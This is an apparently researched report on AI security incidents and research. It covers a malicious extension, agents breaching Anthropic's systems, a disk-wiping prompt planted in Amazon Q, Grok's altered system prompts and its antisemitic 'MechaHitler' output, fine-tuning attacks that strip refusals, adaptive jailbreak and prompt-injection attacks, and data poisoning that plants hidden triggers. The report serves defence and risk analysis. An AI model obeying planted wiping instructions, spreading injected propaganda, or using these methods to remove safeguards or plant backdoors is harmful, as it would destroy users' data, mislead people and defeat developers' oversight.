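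The altered extension tried to give the attackers lasting remote access to each user's computer. This failed on many machines because the code contained errors and one step needed administrator rights. The extension still sent out information about the computer and left behind a program that could remain after the extension was removed. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) adds that Microsoft, which analysed the code, had confirmed with Anthropic that nobody had breached its own systems.

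Making the key read-only was a sensible precaution that stopped the attackers from changing the shared files, but they could still use what they read. Old records of coding sessions led them to a publishing credential. Removing the credentials from the records before sharing them would have prevented this, as would deleting records that nobody needed any more.

Cursor says the attackers did not touch its app, its production environment or its customers' code repositories. In May, an update from a source that Mistral's customers trusted contained malware, and Cursor's users faced much the same danger.

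### Anthropic's Slack

In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's business systems while taking part in its bug bounty programme. Cathedral, founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, sells offensive and defensive hacking services to the American government. Its staff tried for several days without success. They then used AI agents, which got in within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

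The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information, job offers and Slack messages. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов* reports that employees discussed new models in some of those messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, and to contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. If so, Cathedral's report would not be enough to establish what the agents read, and Anthropic would have to rely on its own and its suppliers' logs.

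Anthropic could not repair the faulty software itself, so it switched the products off until their makers confirmed that they had fixed them. That is reasonable for a sales tool but harder to imagine for Slack. According to the commentator thezvi, both OpenAI and Anthropic mainly work on Slack because nobody has had time to find something better. An Anthropic developer who resigned in September had also criticised the company for discussing critical work on ordinary office messaging. Moving everything to a home-made system might not help, since it would also have flaws and fewer outsiders would be looking for them. Keeping only the most sensitive discussions in a separate, closely restricted system would be cheaper and would have limited what an intruder could read here, as it would have at OpenAI in 2023.

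### What a customer of a breached host can check

If Larkfield had paid another company to host its drug-dose assistant, and that company then announced a break-in, Larkfield would want to know whether the intruder had changed the model, copied it, or read the nurses' questions.

Larkfield can partly check for changes. It can download the weight files from the host and compare their digests with those of its own copy. This tests only the stored files, but the nurses' answers come from whatever the host has loaded into its processors. Larkfield can test that too, by sending a few thousand questions to both the host and its own copy of the model. If it turns off randomness in word choice, most answers should match, although hardware differences can cause small discrepancies. A replaced model or a deleted safety instruction would probably show up, but a backdoor could escape this test, as it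 could any other.

An intruder could also have altered the model for a weekend and then restored it. Larkfield could check for this only if it had kept its own record of past questions and answers, so that it could rerun the questions on its clean copy and compare the answers. That record would be another store of sensitive data for someone to steal. The comparison may be harder for a customer that runs a public model through a host, because the host may serve a compressed version whose answers differ from the original's even without tampering.

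Larkfield has no comparable test for copying. Copying a model doesn't change its answers, so the only evidence would be in the host's logs, and Fireworks took a month to go from finding no evidence of access to customers' models to confirming it. Larkfield might recognise a stolen model by its answers if the thief later put it on sale, but not if the thief kept it private.

Larkfield also cannot check whether the host stored the nurses' questions. Notion had a contract on this point, which may help it claim damages but did not let it see what was on Fireworks' machines. Larkfield could plant a fake key in its data and watch for anyone trying to use it. An attempt would prove that somebody had read the data, but the lack of one would not prove that nobody had. Hardware that keeps data encrypted while processing it could reduce how much Larkfield has to trust the host.

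Larkfield has the most control over the keys it gave the host. It can revoke them and search its own logs for every use of them without waiting for the host to finish investigating. Acting quickly matters because early reports are unreliable. If Notion had believed the first report, that the attackers had reached only test data, it would have stayed connected to Fireworks for at least another three days.

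## Altered instructions in live products: Amazon Q Developer and Grok, 2025

An intruder at Larkfield's host could change the answers that nurses receive without touching the model's weights, by editing a few lines of the text that the model receives with every question. In May 2025, somebody changed the instructions given to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it began telling people about South African politics when they had asked about baseball. In July, a release of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, included an instruction, added by an outsider, to delete users' files.

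### Why companies keep instructions with their code

Developers call standing instructions like Larkfield's a system prompt, because the model receives them ahead of the user's messages. Besides giving safety warnings, a system prompt might set a tone, give today's date and list subjects the model should refuse to discuss.

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next. For each message, the serving program adds the system prompt to the conversation and runs the whole text through the weights. If an engineer changes a line of the prompt, the next request contains the new line, and the same weights produce different answers.

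Changing a system's instructions can greatly alter its responses, in ways that are hard to predict. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PolitiFact (2025) that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that models don't precisely understand their system prompts and are still only predicting the next word. An instruction makes some words more likely, and it may do so in conversations that its author never considered.

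Prompts are written in ordinary language, but companies have practical reasons to handle them like code. Part of the text often varies between conversations, so a program has to fill it in. In late 2024, Grok's prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location, according to the independent AI researcher Simon Willison. xAI now publishes the prompts for its chat assistant and the bot that answers people on X as template files in a GitHub repository. If a new line turns out to be a mistake, engineers can restore the old one from the repository's history.

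Developers also use prompts for quick repairs. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the writer Drew Breunig found many "hotfixes", lines that correct problems discovered after release, in a 17,000-word system prompt for Claude. One stated that Donald Trump was president, because Claude's training data ended before he took office. Adding that line was far easier than retraining the model, and an intruder who could write to the file could add one just as easily.

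### The wiping instruction in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is available as an extension for VS Code, the code editor through which thieves reached GitHub's repositories in 2026. On 13 July 2025 an outsider added code to the extension's public repository. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), attributes this to a GitHub token with excessive permissions in the build system's configuration. The release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

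The code contained a paragraph of plain English instructing the assistant to return the user's computer to "a near-factory state" by deleting files, to delete whatever the user kept in the cloud, and to keep going until it had finished. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported these instructions.

The planted code tried to start the assistant with the paragraph as its task, as if the user had asked for it, rather than as a system prompt. Amazon's model could have carried out the task without being altered, because a coding assistant can already run commands on its user's machine. A scanner that looks for known malicious programs is also unlikely to flag a paragraph of English.

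The extension had more than 964,000 installations, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). That figure covers every installation since the extension's launch, so it overstates how many people had the bad version, 1.84.0. AWS's bulletin gives no separate number for that version.

AWS reported that the planted code did no damage because it contained a syntax error. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, explains that the code ran when the extension started, but the error stopped it from calling the assistant. The hacker claimed to have made the code defective on purpose, as a warning, to see whether Amazon would admit to bad security. AWS doesn't say whether the error was deliberate. Either way, the error protected customers, since no check at AWS had stopped the release.

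AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0. It told customers to stop using all installations of 1.84.0, including modified copies. Its earlier advice was milder. A spokesperson had told Tom's Hardware that customers could install the new version "as an added precaution" (*Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant*).

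AWS handled the repair better than the disclosure. Its first bulletin, published on 23 July, the evening after 404 Media's story appeared, described an attempt at "a potentially unapproved code modification". AWS did not say until 25 July that the malicious code had gone out to customers. Kevin McLaughlin wrote in The Information that if the hacker was testing whether Amazon would own up, AWS had failed.

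The newsletter Last Week in AWS questioned how AWS could know that no customer had been harmed, since the assistant would have recorded its deletions in a file on the user's own machine, which AWS could not inspect. This was a good objection to AWS's first statement, in which the company did not explain how it knew. It is much weaker against the later explanation that an error kept the code from calling the assistant. If so, AWS did not need to search anyone's computer, and outsiders with a copy of version 1.84.0 can check the error.

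AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) describes another fault in Amazon's build settings, which affected four of the company's public repositories and could also have let in inappropriate code.

### Grok and South Africa

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's internal policies. The topic was "white genocide" in South Africa, an allegation that the country's government denies.

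Grok brought up "white genocide" in conversations on almost any subject. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then delivered a monologue about attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about white genocide, Newsday (2025) reported.

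Nobody has reported an outside intrusion. Newsday attributes the change to an xAI employee, and the company said whoever made it had bypassed the existing review process. The case therefore shows how a changed instruction affects a running product. It doesn't show how an outsider could break in, though one with that employee's login might have been able to make the same change.

xAI did not publish the offending line. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor, got Grok to produce what it presented as the text, which told it to reflect the genocide narrative "even if the query is unrelated", according to Futurism. That would explain the dog show. But chatbots invent things, and Platformer rightly warned against trusting Grok's account of its own prompt. Golbeck thought that somebody had intended a narrower change and made a mistake.

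xAI gave its explanation late on Thursday 15 May. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on each change. It also promised to add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and to set up a 24-hour monitoring team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI already had reason to want such checks. In February, Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking for confirmation, and the company reversed the change.

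### What the new rules missed

Less than two months after the May incident, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July that restored old instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

xAI did not accuse anyone of evading review this time. A rule that a colleague must approve each edit to the prompt may not help when the edit is to a program that decides which instructions to load. The reviewer sees a change to the program and may not realise that it also changes the instructions.

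Publishing the prompts did not expose the problem either. Willison first suspected a published line that encouraged politically incorrect claims, and NPR reported that xAI had removed the directive on 8 July. The company later blamed three other lines, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison could not find that text in the history of the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand. Anyone reviewing the public repository had been reading different instructions from those in use. He recommended that xAI make the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

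xAI found the three lines by experiment, including ablations, in which engineers remove parts of the text and see whether the behaviour stops. Another of the lines told Grok to reflect the tone and context of a post. That sounds harmless, but in a thread full of hate speech it led Grok to join in.

xAI blamed the prompt, not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The programmer Ian Bicking found this hard to believe, since a small prompt change cannot push other models into praising Nazis. Willison thought that even if the prompt had triggered Grok's behavior, xAI must have been laxer about safety than other developers.

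They have a point, and a company has an obvious reason to blame something it can fix in a day. But Grok's behaviour changed soon after the update, so the instructions were probably at least part of the cause. How much harm an intruder can do by changing a prompt depends on which instructions the model was trained to refuse. Deleting a dose warning would work despite that training, because leaving out a sentence is not something the model was trained to refuse.

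### How long each change lasted, and who noticed

Amazon's compromised version was the current release for about 31 hours, from the evening of 17 July to the early morning of 19 July UTC, according to Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*. The planted code had been in the public repository for four days before that version came out, and nobody stopped the release.

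xAI gave no end time for the May change to Grok. Users noticed the strange answers on Wednesday afternoon, according to CNBC (2025), and Newsday reported fixes the same day. The change probably lasted between 6 and 21 hours, depending on when on Wednesday the fixes came. The July instructions were live for 16 hours, although xAI's staff had noticed the bad replies that morning.

AWS said it acted on a report from security researchers. iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* identifies them as members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had reported a flaw in AWS's build service. Last Week in AWS instead says a reporter's questions prompted the response. AWS removed the code five days before the reporter's story appeared, which fits AWS's account better, but the reporter may have contacted AWS before publishing.

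At xAI, members of the public did much to detect the problem. Grok replies to people publicly on X, so a long political reply to a picture of a dog was easy to notice.

A less noticeable change could last much longer. If an intruder deletes Larkfield's instruction to warn nurses near the maximum dose, every answer will still look normal, and few nurses will report the absence of a warning they did not expect. X users caught a similar change, Grok's February instruction, but they were already looking for political bias, and xAI deliberately let them see the prompt. Larkfield's nurses have no reason to suspect anything and cannot read the instructions.

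An instruction can also apply to only some users. Willison describes attacks that the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated on Grok in 2024. Because the prompt contained each user's location, a planted instruction could make Grok replace one city's name with another only for users in the United States. An engineer testing from Germany would have seen nothing wrong. Hidden triggers in a model's weights can have a similar effect, but they leave no suspicious sentence for an investigator to find.

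A company can catch even subtle changes by having a program continually compare the instructions in use with an approved copy. The program has to check the text that reaches the model, because checking the file in the repository would have missed Grok's old instructions in July. It also needs an approved copy that an intruder cannot edit. Amazon's repository could not have served as that copy, because the intruder there had added the destructive text to it.

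### Restoring a prompt and repairing a model

xAI runs Grok on its own servers, so it could restore the prompt there and users would get the repaired version with their next question. In July it took the X bot offline while it worked on the problem, though people could still use Grok in a private tab, according to KION. AWS had a harder job because its extension runs on customers' computers. It prepared a clean version within hours of removing the code, but every customer with 1.84.0 still had to receive the update.

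Restoring an instruction does not undo what the product has already said or done. At Larkfield, some nurses might already have given the wrong dose. Many of Grok's off-topic replies were deleted in May. A few days after the July incident, the newly released Grok 4 was still giving its surname as MechaHitler when people asked, because it had no surname and searched the internet, where it found the jokes about its predecessor. xAI responded by adding another line to the prompt, telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

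Repairing a changed model can be almost as quick if the intruder only replaced the finished weight files. Larkfield would load a clean copy, if it had kept one and could tell it was clean. The repair would take much longer if the intruder had altered the training data, because every version trained on that data might have the fault.

xAI's engineers could test the sentences in Grok's prompt and identify three. A model has billions of weights, and none of them corresponds to a sentence that an engineer can delete. Developers do have some ability to alter a model from within. In 2024 Anthropic made a version of Claude that was obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge by finding the parts of the model that represented the bridge and amplifying them, which Platformer describes as much more involved than editing a prompt. Anthropic also knew what it was looking for. Larkfield might know only that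 some answers about one drug were wrong.

Larkfield would then have to find the altered examples, go back to a version of the model from before they entered the training data, and train it again. Until it finished, it could offer the nurses an older model or none.

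## Experiments with copied weights and poisoned training data

No theft of a leading closed model's weights has been confirmed, so the best evidence on what a thief or saboteur would gain comes from researchers who attack models they already have. Most use open-weight models, which are a reasonable stand-in for stolen ones because anyone with the files can retrain the model and query it in private.

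### Removing refusals from a copy

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. They then train it on far fewer examples to answer helpfully and refuse dangerous requests. Someone who has the weights can continue this later training with their own examples, a process called fine-tuning. The model usually still has the knowledge needed for a dangerous answer, so the new examples only have to train it to stop refusing.

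Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering in *TamperBench*. They tried many settings for each attack and scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a specific and convincing one. All 21 models ended above 0.74, and the ordinary models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90.

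The researchers counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, the results would overstate the danger, since a model that will explain anything is of little use to a thief if it no longer knows much. When the researchers pushed one model, Qwen3-8B, towards harmful answers regardless of the effect on its other abilities, its score fell from 59% to 18%.

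The attacks need very little data. With 64 examples, Hossain and colleagues brought a model with 70 billion weights to 0.93. A related model with 8 billion weights reached 0.83 under the same kind of attack. They tested only two models with more than 8 billion weights, but neither was harder to tamper with. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) includes 51 harmful training requests, and *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites a method that needs a single prompt.

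The attacks are also cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of one hostile fine-tuning run at about $50 of processor time, if the attacker already has suitable examples and knows how to fine-tune a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes an older experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 2023 model, for under $200. A leading closed model is much larger, so fine-tuning a stolen copy would take more processors and cost more, but probably still a tiny fraction of what the developer spent on training it.

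OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss-120b before releasing the model's weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it did as well as before on general tests. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to try to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, assuming an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of more than a million dollars.

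That second effort achieved much less. The retrained model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests, although it did about as well as o3 on biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the model had not reached the level OpenAI calls "High" in either field. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but it published the scores and the comparisons with other companies' models.

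Attackers with little money could easily remove a model's refusals, but even OpenAI found it hard to add new abilities, so the danger of a stolen copy depends mostly on what the model could already do when it was stolen. OpenAI released gpt-oss because it judged the model's worst uses tolerable. Companies have made no such judgement about the models they keep closed. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A thief who fine-tuned one of those models to remove its refusals would get whatever help it could give with such weapons.

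### Attempts to make refusals permanent

A stolen model would be less dangerous if its refusals survived fine-tuning, a property researchers call tamper resistance. One method, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during the developer's own training and rewards the model for refusing after these attacks. Another, SEAM, arranges the weights so that harmful training also damages the model's general abilities, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

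Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two attacks on these defences that need little compute and no training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that a model with 8 billion weights answered before and after the more effective attack. The columns are three standard sets of harmful requests.

| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
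|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM's designers built it to resist fine-tuning, so it offered little protection against other attacks. TAR held up better, but it is unclear by how much. On HarmBench, Kuo and colleagues report 33% in one place and 77% in another for what they describe as the same search. They also counted a request as answered if any one of 96 variants of the attack worked. That is fair for a private copy, since its holder can try all 96, though it would be unfair for a monitored service.

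TAR's better result came with a loss of general ability. Hossain and colleagues found that a published model with this defence answered 18% of the questions on their general test correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. No company would ship a model that had lost so much ability just to make it less rewarding to steal.

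They also ran their own tests of seven defences on three models. Four of the defences made almost no difference on the two models that had already had safety training. When the researchers weakened the attack by limiting its length and making only 2% of its data harmful, some defences did much better, and one reduced the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, where it can impose such limits, but the company cannot limit how a thief trains a stolen copy.

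Defences against tampering also tend to prove less resistant in outside tests than their inventors report. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (each step is one update of the weights). When outsiders tested such defences, the best lasted several hundred steps. The review lists resistance to harmful fine-tuning among the field's unsolved problems.

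### Keeping the knowledge out of the model

An attacker who removes a model's refusals cannot extract dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents that contained terms linked to dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects and withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on 300 million tokens of biology text. The researchers report that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after pretraining.

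Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute this result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that the same model can exist in many numerical forms that behave identically but learn at different speeds. Suppose an answer depends on the product of two weights. Weights of 2 and 6 give 12, and so do weights of 12 and 1. If training adds 0.1 to the second weight, the first product becomes 12.2 and the second becomes 13.2. An attacker can therefore, with almost no effort, rewrite a model into a form that learns faster before training it.

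A test of this on the models from *Deep Ignorance* used a short attack of 293 steps and measured accuracy on the biology questions used in the attack and on held-out questions. The unfiltered model reached 69% on the training questions and 60% on the held-out ones. The filtered model reached 59% and 45% before the rewrite, and 69% and 54% after it.

Rosati and colleagues' results do not quite support their conclusion that the earlier tamper resistance was simply an artefact of the form of the model's weights. The rewrite closed the gap on questions the model had practised, which it could have memorised. On new questions, which better test whether it had regained the knowledge, the filtered model was still 6 percentage points behind. The team ran each attack only three times, and results varied by several points between runs, so it is unclear whether the remaining gap is real. The attack also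 lasted only 293 steps, which does not show what would happen over 10,000.

Still, a developer can no longer rely on a resistance figure measured on only one form of a model, even for newer methods. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by actively suppressing a subject throughout pretraining. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. The test used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in, on a model with one billion weights. It would be worth repeating after the kind of rewrite that Rosati's team used.

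Filtering has two other limits that greater resistance would not remove. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool, and none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who combined this with fine-tuning. The second limit is commercial, because a developer can filter out only what its customers can do without. Larkfield cannot keep toxic doses out of a model meant to warn nurses about them, and a company that sells a general assistant to biologists has much the same problem.

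### Attacks worked out on a private copy

A thief can also leave the stolen copy's refusals in place and use the copy to search for a way past the deployed system's refusals. This approach dates to 2023, when Andy Zou and colleagues published an automated method for finding text that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. They found the text using open models and showed that it sometimes worked on commercial chatbots too, though more often on some than others.

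Researchers call this carry-over "transfer". It happens because models trained on similar text in similar ways share some weaknesses, but it is unreliable because their weights differ. An attacker who has only a similar model must try each candidate attack on the real service to learn whether it works. Each failure uses up an attempt and may alert the provider.

A copy of the deployed model removes this uncertainty, because the attacker practises on the same weights. Conditions can still differ somewhat, because the product adds its own standing instructions, may run the model in a compressed form, and chooses words with some randomness. A thief who has also taken the source code can reproduce most of these conditions. Even after the company replaces the model, the new version may be similar enough that much of what the attacker learned still applies.

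The copy also lets the thief make as many attempts as they can pay for. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that the 2023 method uses 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to find a phrase of only 20 tokens. Few services would let a stranger send that many unnoticed.

### How defences fare when the attacker adapts

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do something its developer forbids. Others targeted prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads for a user. Prompt injection matters more for people who rely on a deployed assistant, because it can make the assistant delete their files or send their data to a stranger.

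Nasr's team adapted its attacks to each of these defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of the defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tested against fixed lists of old attacks or automated attacks designed for something else. One defence against prompt injection let through 2% of attacks on a standard test and 96% when the attack was adapted to it.

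These figures do not mean that nine out of ten attempts on a real chatbot would work. The researchers used a large amount of computing power and tested whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it took to make it fail. A real service can also suspend an account after repeated suspicious failures. But a thief who practises on a private copy is in much the same position as the researchers, at least as far as the model itself is concerned.

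The team's findings also suggest that white-box attacks give less of an advantage than is usually assumed. Methods that use the weights to calculate how to change a prompt were still unreliable, and the researchers generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly. In an online competition with more than 500 participants, people collectively succeeded every time on a selected set of tasks, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. With today's methods, a thief may therefore gain more from having a private copy than from seeing its weights, though that could change if somebody finds a better way to calculate attacks.

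### The safeguards that stay on the company's servers

Once an attacker knows how to defeat the model's refusals, only the filters, monitoring and account controls still protect the deployed service.

Filters alone offer little protection. Nasr and colleagues tested four prompt-injection filters and got past three more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. However, their automated attack had access to whether each attempt had triggered the filter and to the filter's confidence score. A thief who has only the main model's weights lacks this information and must practise against the filter on the live service, where the company can monitor the attempts.

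A thief who has also copied the filter can rehearse the whole attack in private and use the live service only once. Companies therefore have a good reason to store the filter's files separately from the model's, under different credentials. A filter is usually much smaller than the model it protects, so a company that knows its filter was stolen can train a replacement fairly quickly. Nasr's team still thinks filters are worth having because they stop careless attackers.

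Monitoring and account limits are useful because they do not depend on recognising particular wording. A company can notice that a new customer is asking hundreds of versions of one question, or that an assistant has started sending files to an unfamiliar address. These defences work less well against an attacker who has already developed the attack and needs to ask only one question.

### How few documents it takes to poison a model

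An intruder who can write to a company's training data can do damage without copying anything. Researchers used to assume that a poisoner had to control a certain share of the data, such as 0.1%. At that share, poisoning a training set of 260 billion tokens would take 260 million tokens of text, which is a lot to write and hard to hide.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the poisoned share of the training data hardly matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish into each training set, aiming to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense.

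Poisoning the training data with 100 documents did not work, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models were no harder to poison than the smallest, even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or roughly one document in 600,000 if the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones.

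The researchers chose gibberish because it is fairly harmless and they could measure it straight after pretraining. Gibberish is also very easy for a model to learn, and no user could miss it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can pick up a rare signal from a large amount of clean text, but not that 250 documents would teach it to understate the danger of one drug in fluent, plausible sentences. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour may need more data.

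The researchers also tested something closer to real harm at a later stage of training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed the request. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The pattern was the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service. They also describe an older experiment in which about 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. That is quite similar to making Larkfield's assistant treat one brand of drug as safe, although the model in that experiment was much simpler.

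It is less certain that a backdoor would survive until the model reached users. After pretraining, a developer trains the model further to be helpful and safe, which might weaken or erase the backdoor. Souly's team did not test whether the gibberish trigger survived that stage. In another experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, and the behaviour faded slowly as they continued training it on clean text. They describe earlier research on the question as inconclusive. One study found that similar backdoors survived later training, but it used less training text than large models normally get. Another found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but the researchers had not planted them during pretraining.

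Most of this research is about attackers who put poisoned pages on the public web and hope that a developer collects them. An intruder inside the company's network can choose the data that the developer will use last, so that little clean training follows, and can see whether the company's checks have removed the poisoned examples. An intruder who can also replace the finished weights doesn't need to poison any data. They could fine-tune a copy and replace the original with it, and the experiments on removing refusals suggest that a few dozen examples might be enough to change how the model behaves.

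### Finding what a poisoner has planted

A tester who does not know a backdoor's trigger is unlikely to expose the backdoor by trying similar phrases. In the fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned models still refused nearly all harmful requests when the researchers used phrases that resembled the trigger. The poisoned Llama model also did about as well as a clean one on standard tests of ability, so its scores would not have revealed the poisoning.

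A developer could look for the poisoned documents before training. Those in the main experiment would be fairly easy to find, since each ends in several hundred tokens of random text. Documents that misstate the risks of a drug in good medical prose would be much harder to find, because a filter would have to detect the factual error. Souly and colleagues left detection to future research and did not measure how often a developer would find planted behaviour, so Larkfield cannot use their results to estimate its chance of catching a backdoor before the nurses did.

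Larkfield has one advantage over a developer worried about poisoned web pages, because the intruder changed data that Larkfield already held. Digests recorded when Larkfield first collected the data would reveal the altered files, as they would have for Hugging Face's packages. But the digests would not distinguish an intruder's additions from the many that Larkfield's staff make, unless the record includes who approved each addition.

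For swapped weights, too, comparing digests is far more reliable than trying to find a hidden trigger by asking the model questions.

### Which safeguards survive the theft of the code

In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the machinery and the instructions. Security engineers now state Kerckhoffs's principle more generally: a system should stay secure when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. The reason is that many people have to know how a system works, so its design will probably leak, and a new design takes years. A key is a short random number that few people need to know, and the owner can replace it in minutes.

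If every safeguard at an AI company met this standard, the theft of its source code would do its users no direct harm, provided the code contained no live keys. One of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked provides a small test of how much secrecy helps in practice. It relies on a hidden instruction that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of how it worked.

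Secrecy stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. But the defence still failed three times out of four while its secret was safe, so it provided little security even then. One defence is not enough to establish a general rule, and secrecy may help more when the underlying design is stronger.

Logins, encryption and code signing meet the principle well. An intruder who has read every line of the program that checks passwords still cannot get in without a password, unless the program has a flaw. The login fault at OpenAI in July 2026 is consistent with this, because it was a design mistake that the researchers found without having the code.

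Refusal training does not meet the principle, because someone who has the weights can remove the refusals for the price of a cheap dinner or a hotel room, depending on the model and the method. The weights themselves make a very bad key, even if they count as the secret key that the principle allows a company to keep. They can fill terabytes, they have to be on every machine that serves users, and replacing them with something truly different means paying for the training again.

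Knowing a filter's rules helps an attacker a great deal, but a company that notices the theft can make the harm temporary by changing the rules. Limits on how much an account can do still slow an attacker who knows the threshold, but they are less effective because the attacker can stay just below it or spread the work over many accounts.

Among the model's own safeguards, removing dangerous knowledge from the training data comes closest to withstanding a theft. An attacker who knows exactly what the developer removed still has to find that information elsewhere and put it back. If Rosati's team is right, putting it back may be easier than it first seemed, but many of the people the safeguard is meant to stop do not have the information.

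So secret code mainly protects systems with weak safeguards, and only while it stays secret. A company with many weak safeguards still has reason to guard its code, since it cannot replace them all at once. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to give the people who test their defences full details of how those defences work. A company that does this finds out what a thief could learn from its code while there is still time to change it.

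## RAND's threat model and security levels for model weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals, so a company that relies on those refusals has to keep others from getting the weights. The difficulty depends on the attacker, since measures that stop a hobbyist won't stop an intelligence agency. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, therefore grades attackers from one to five and defences on a matching scale. People now use these grades as shorthand when they argue about AI companies' security.

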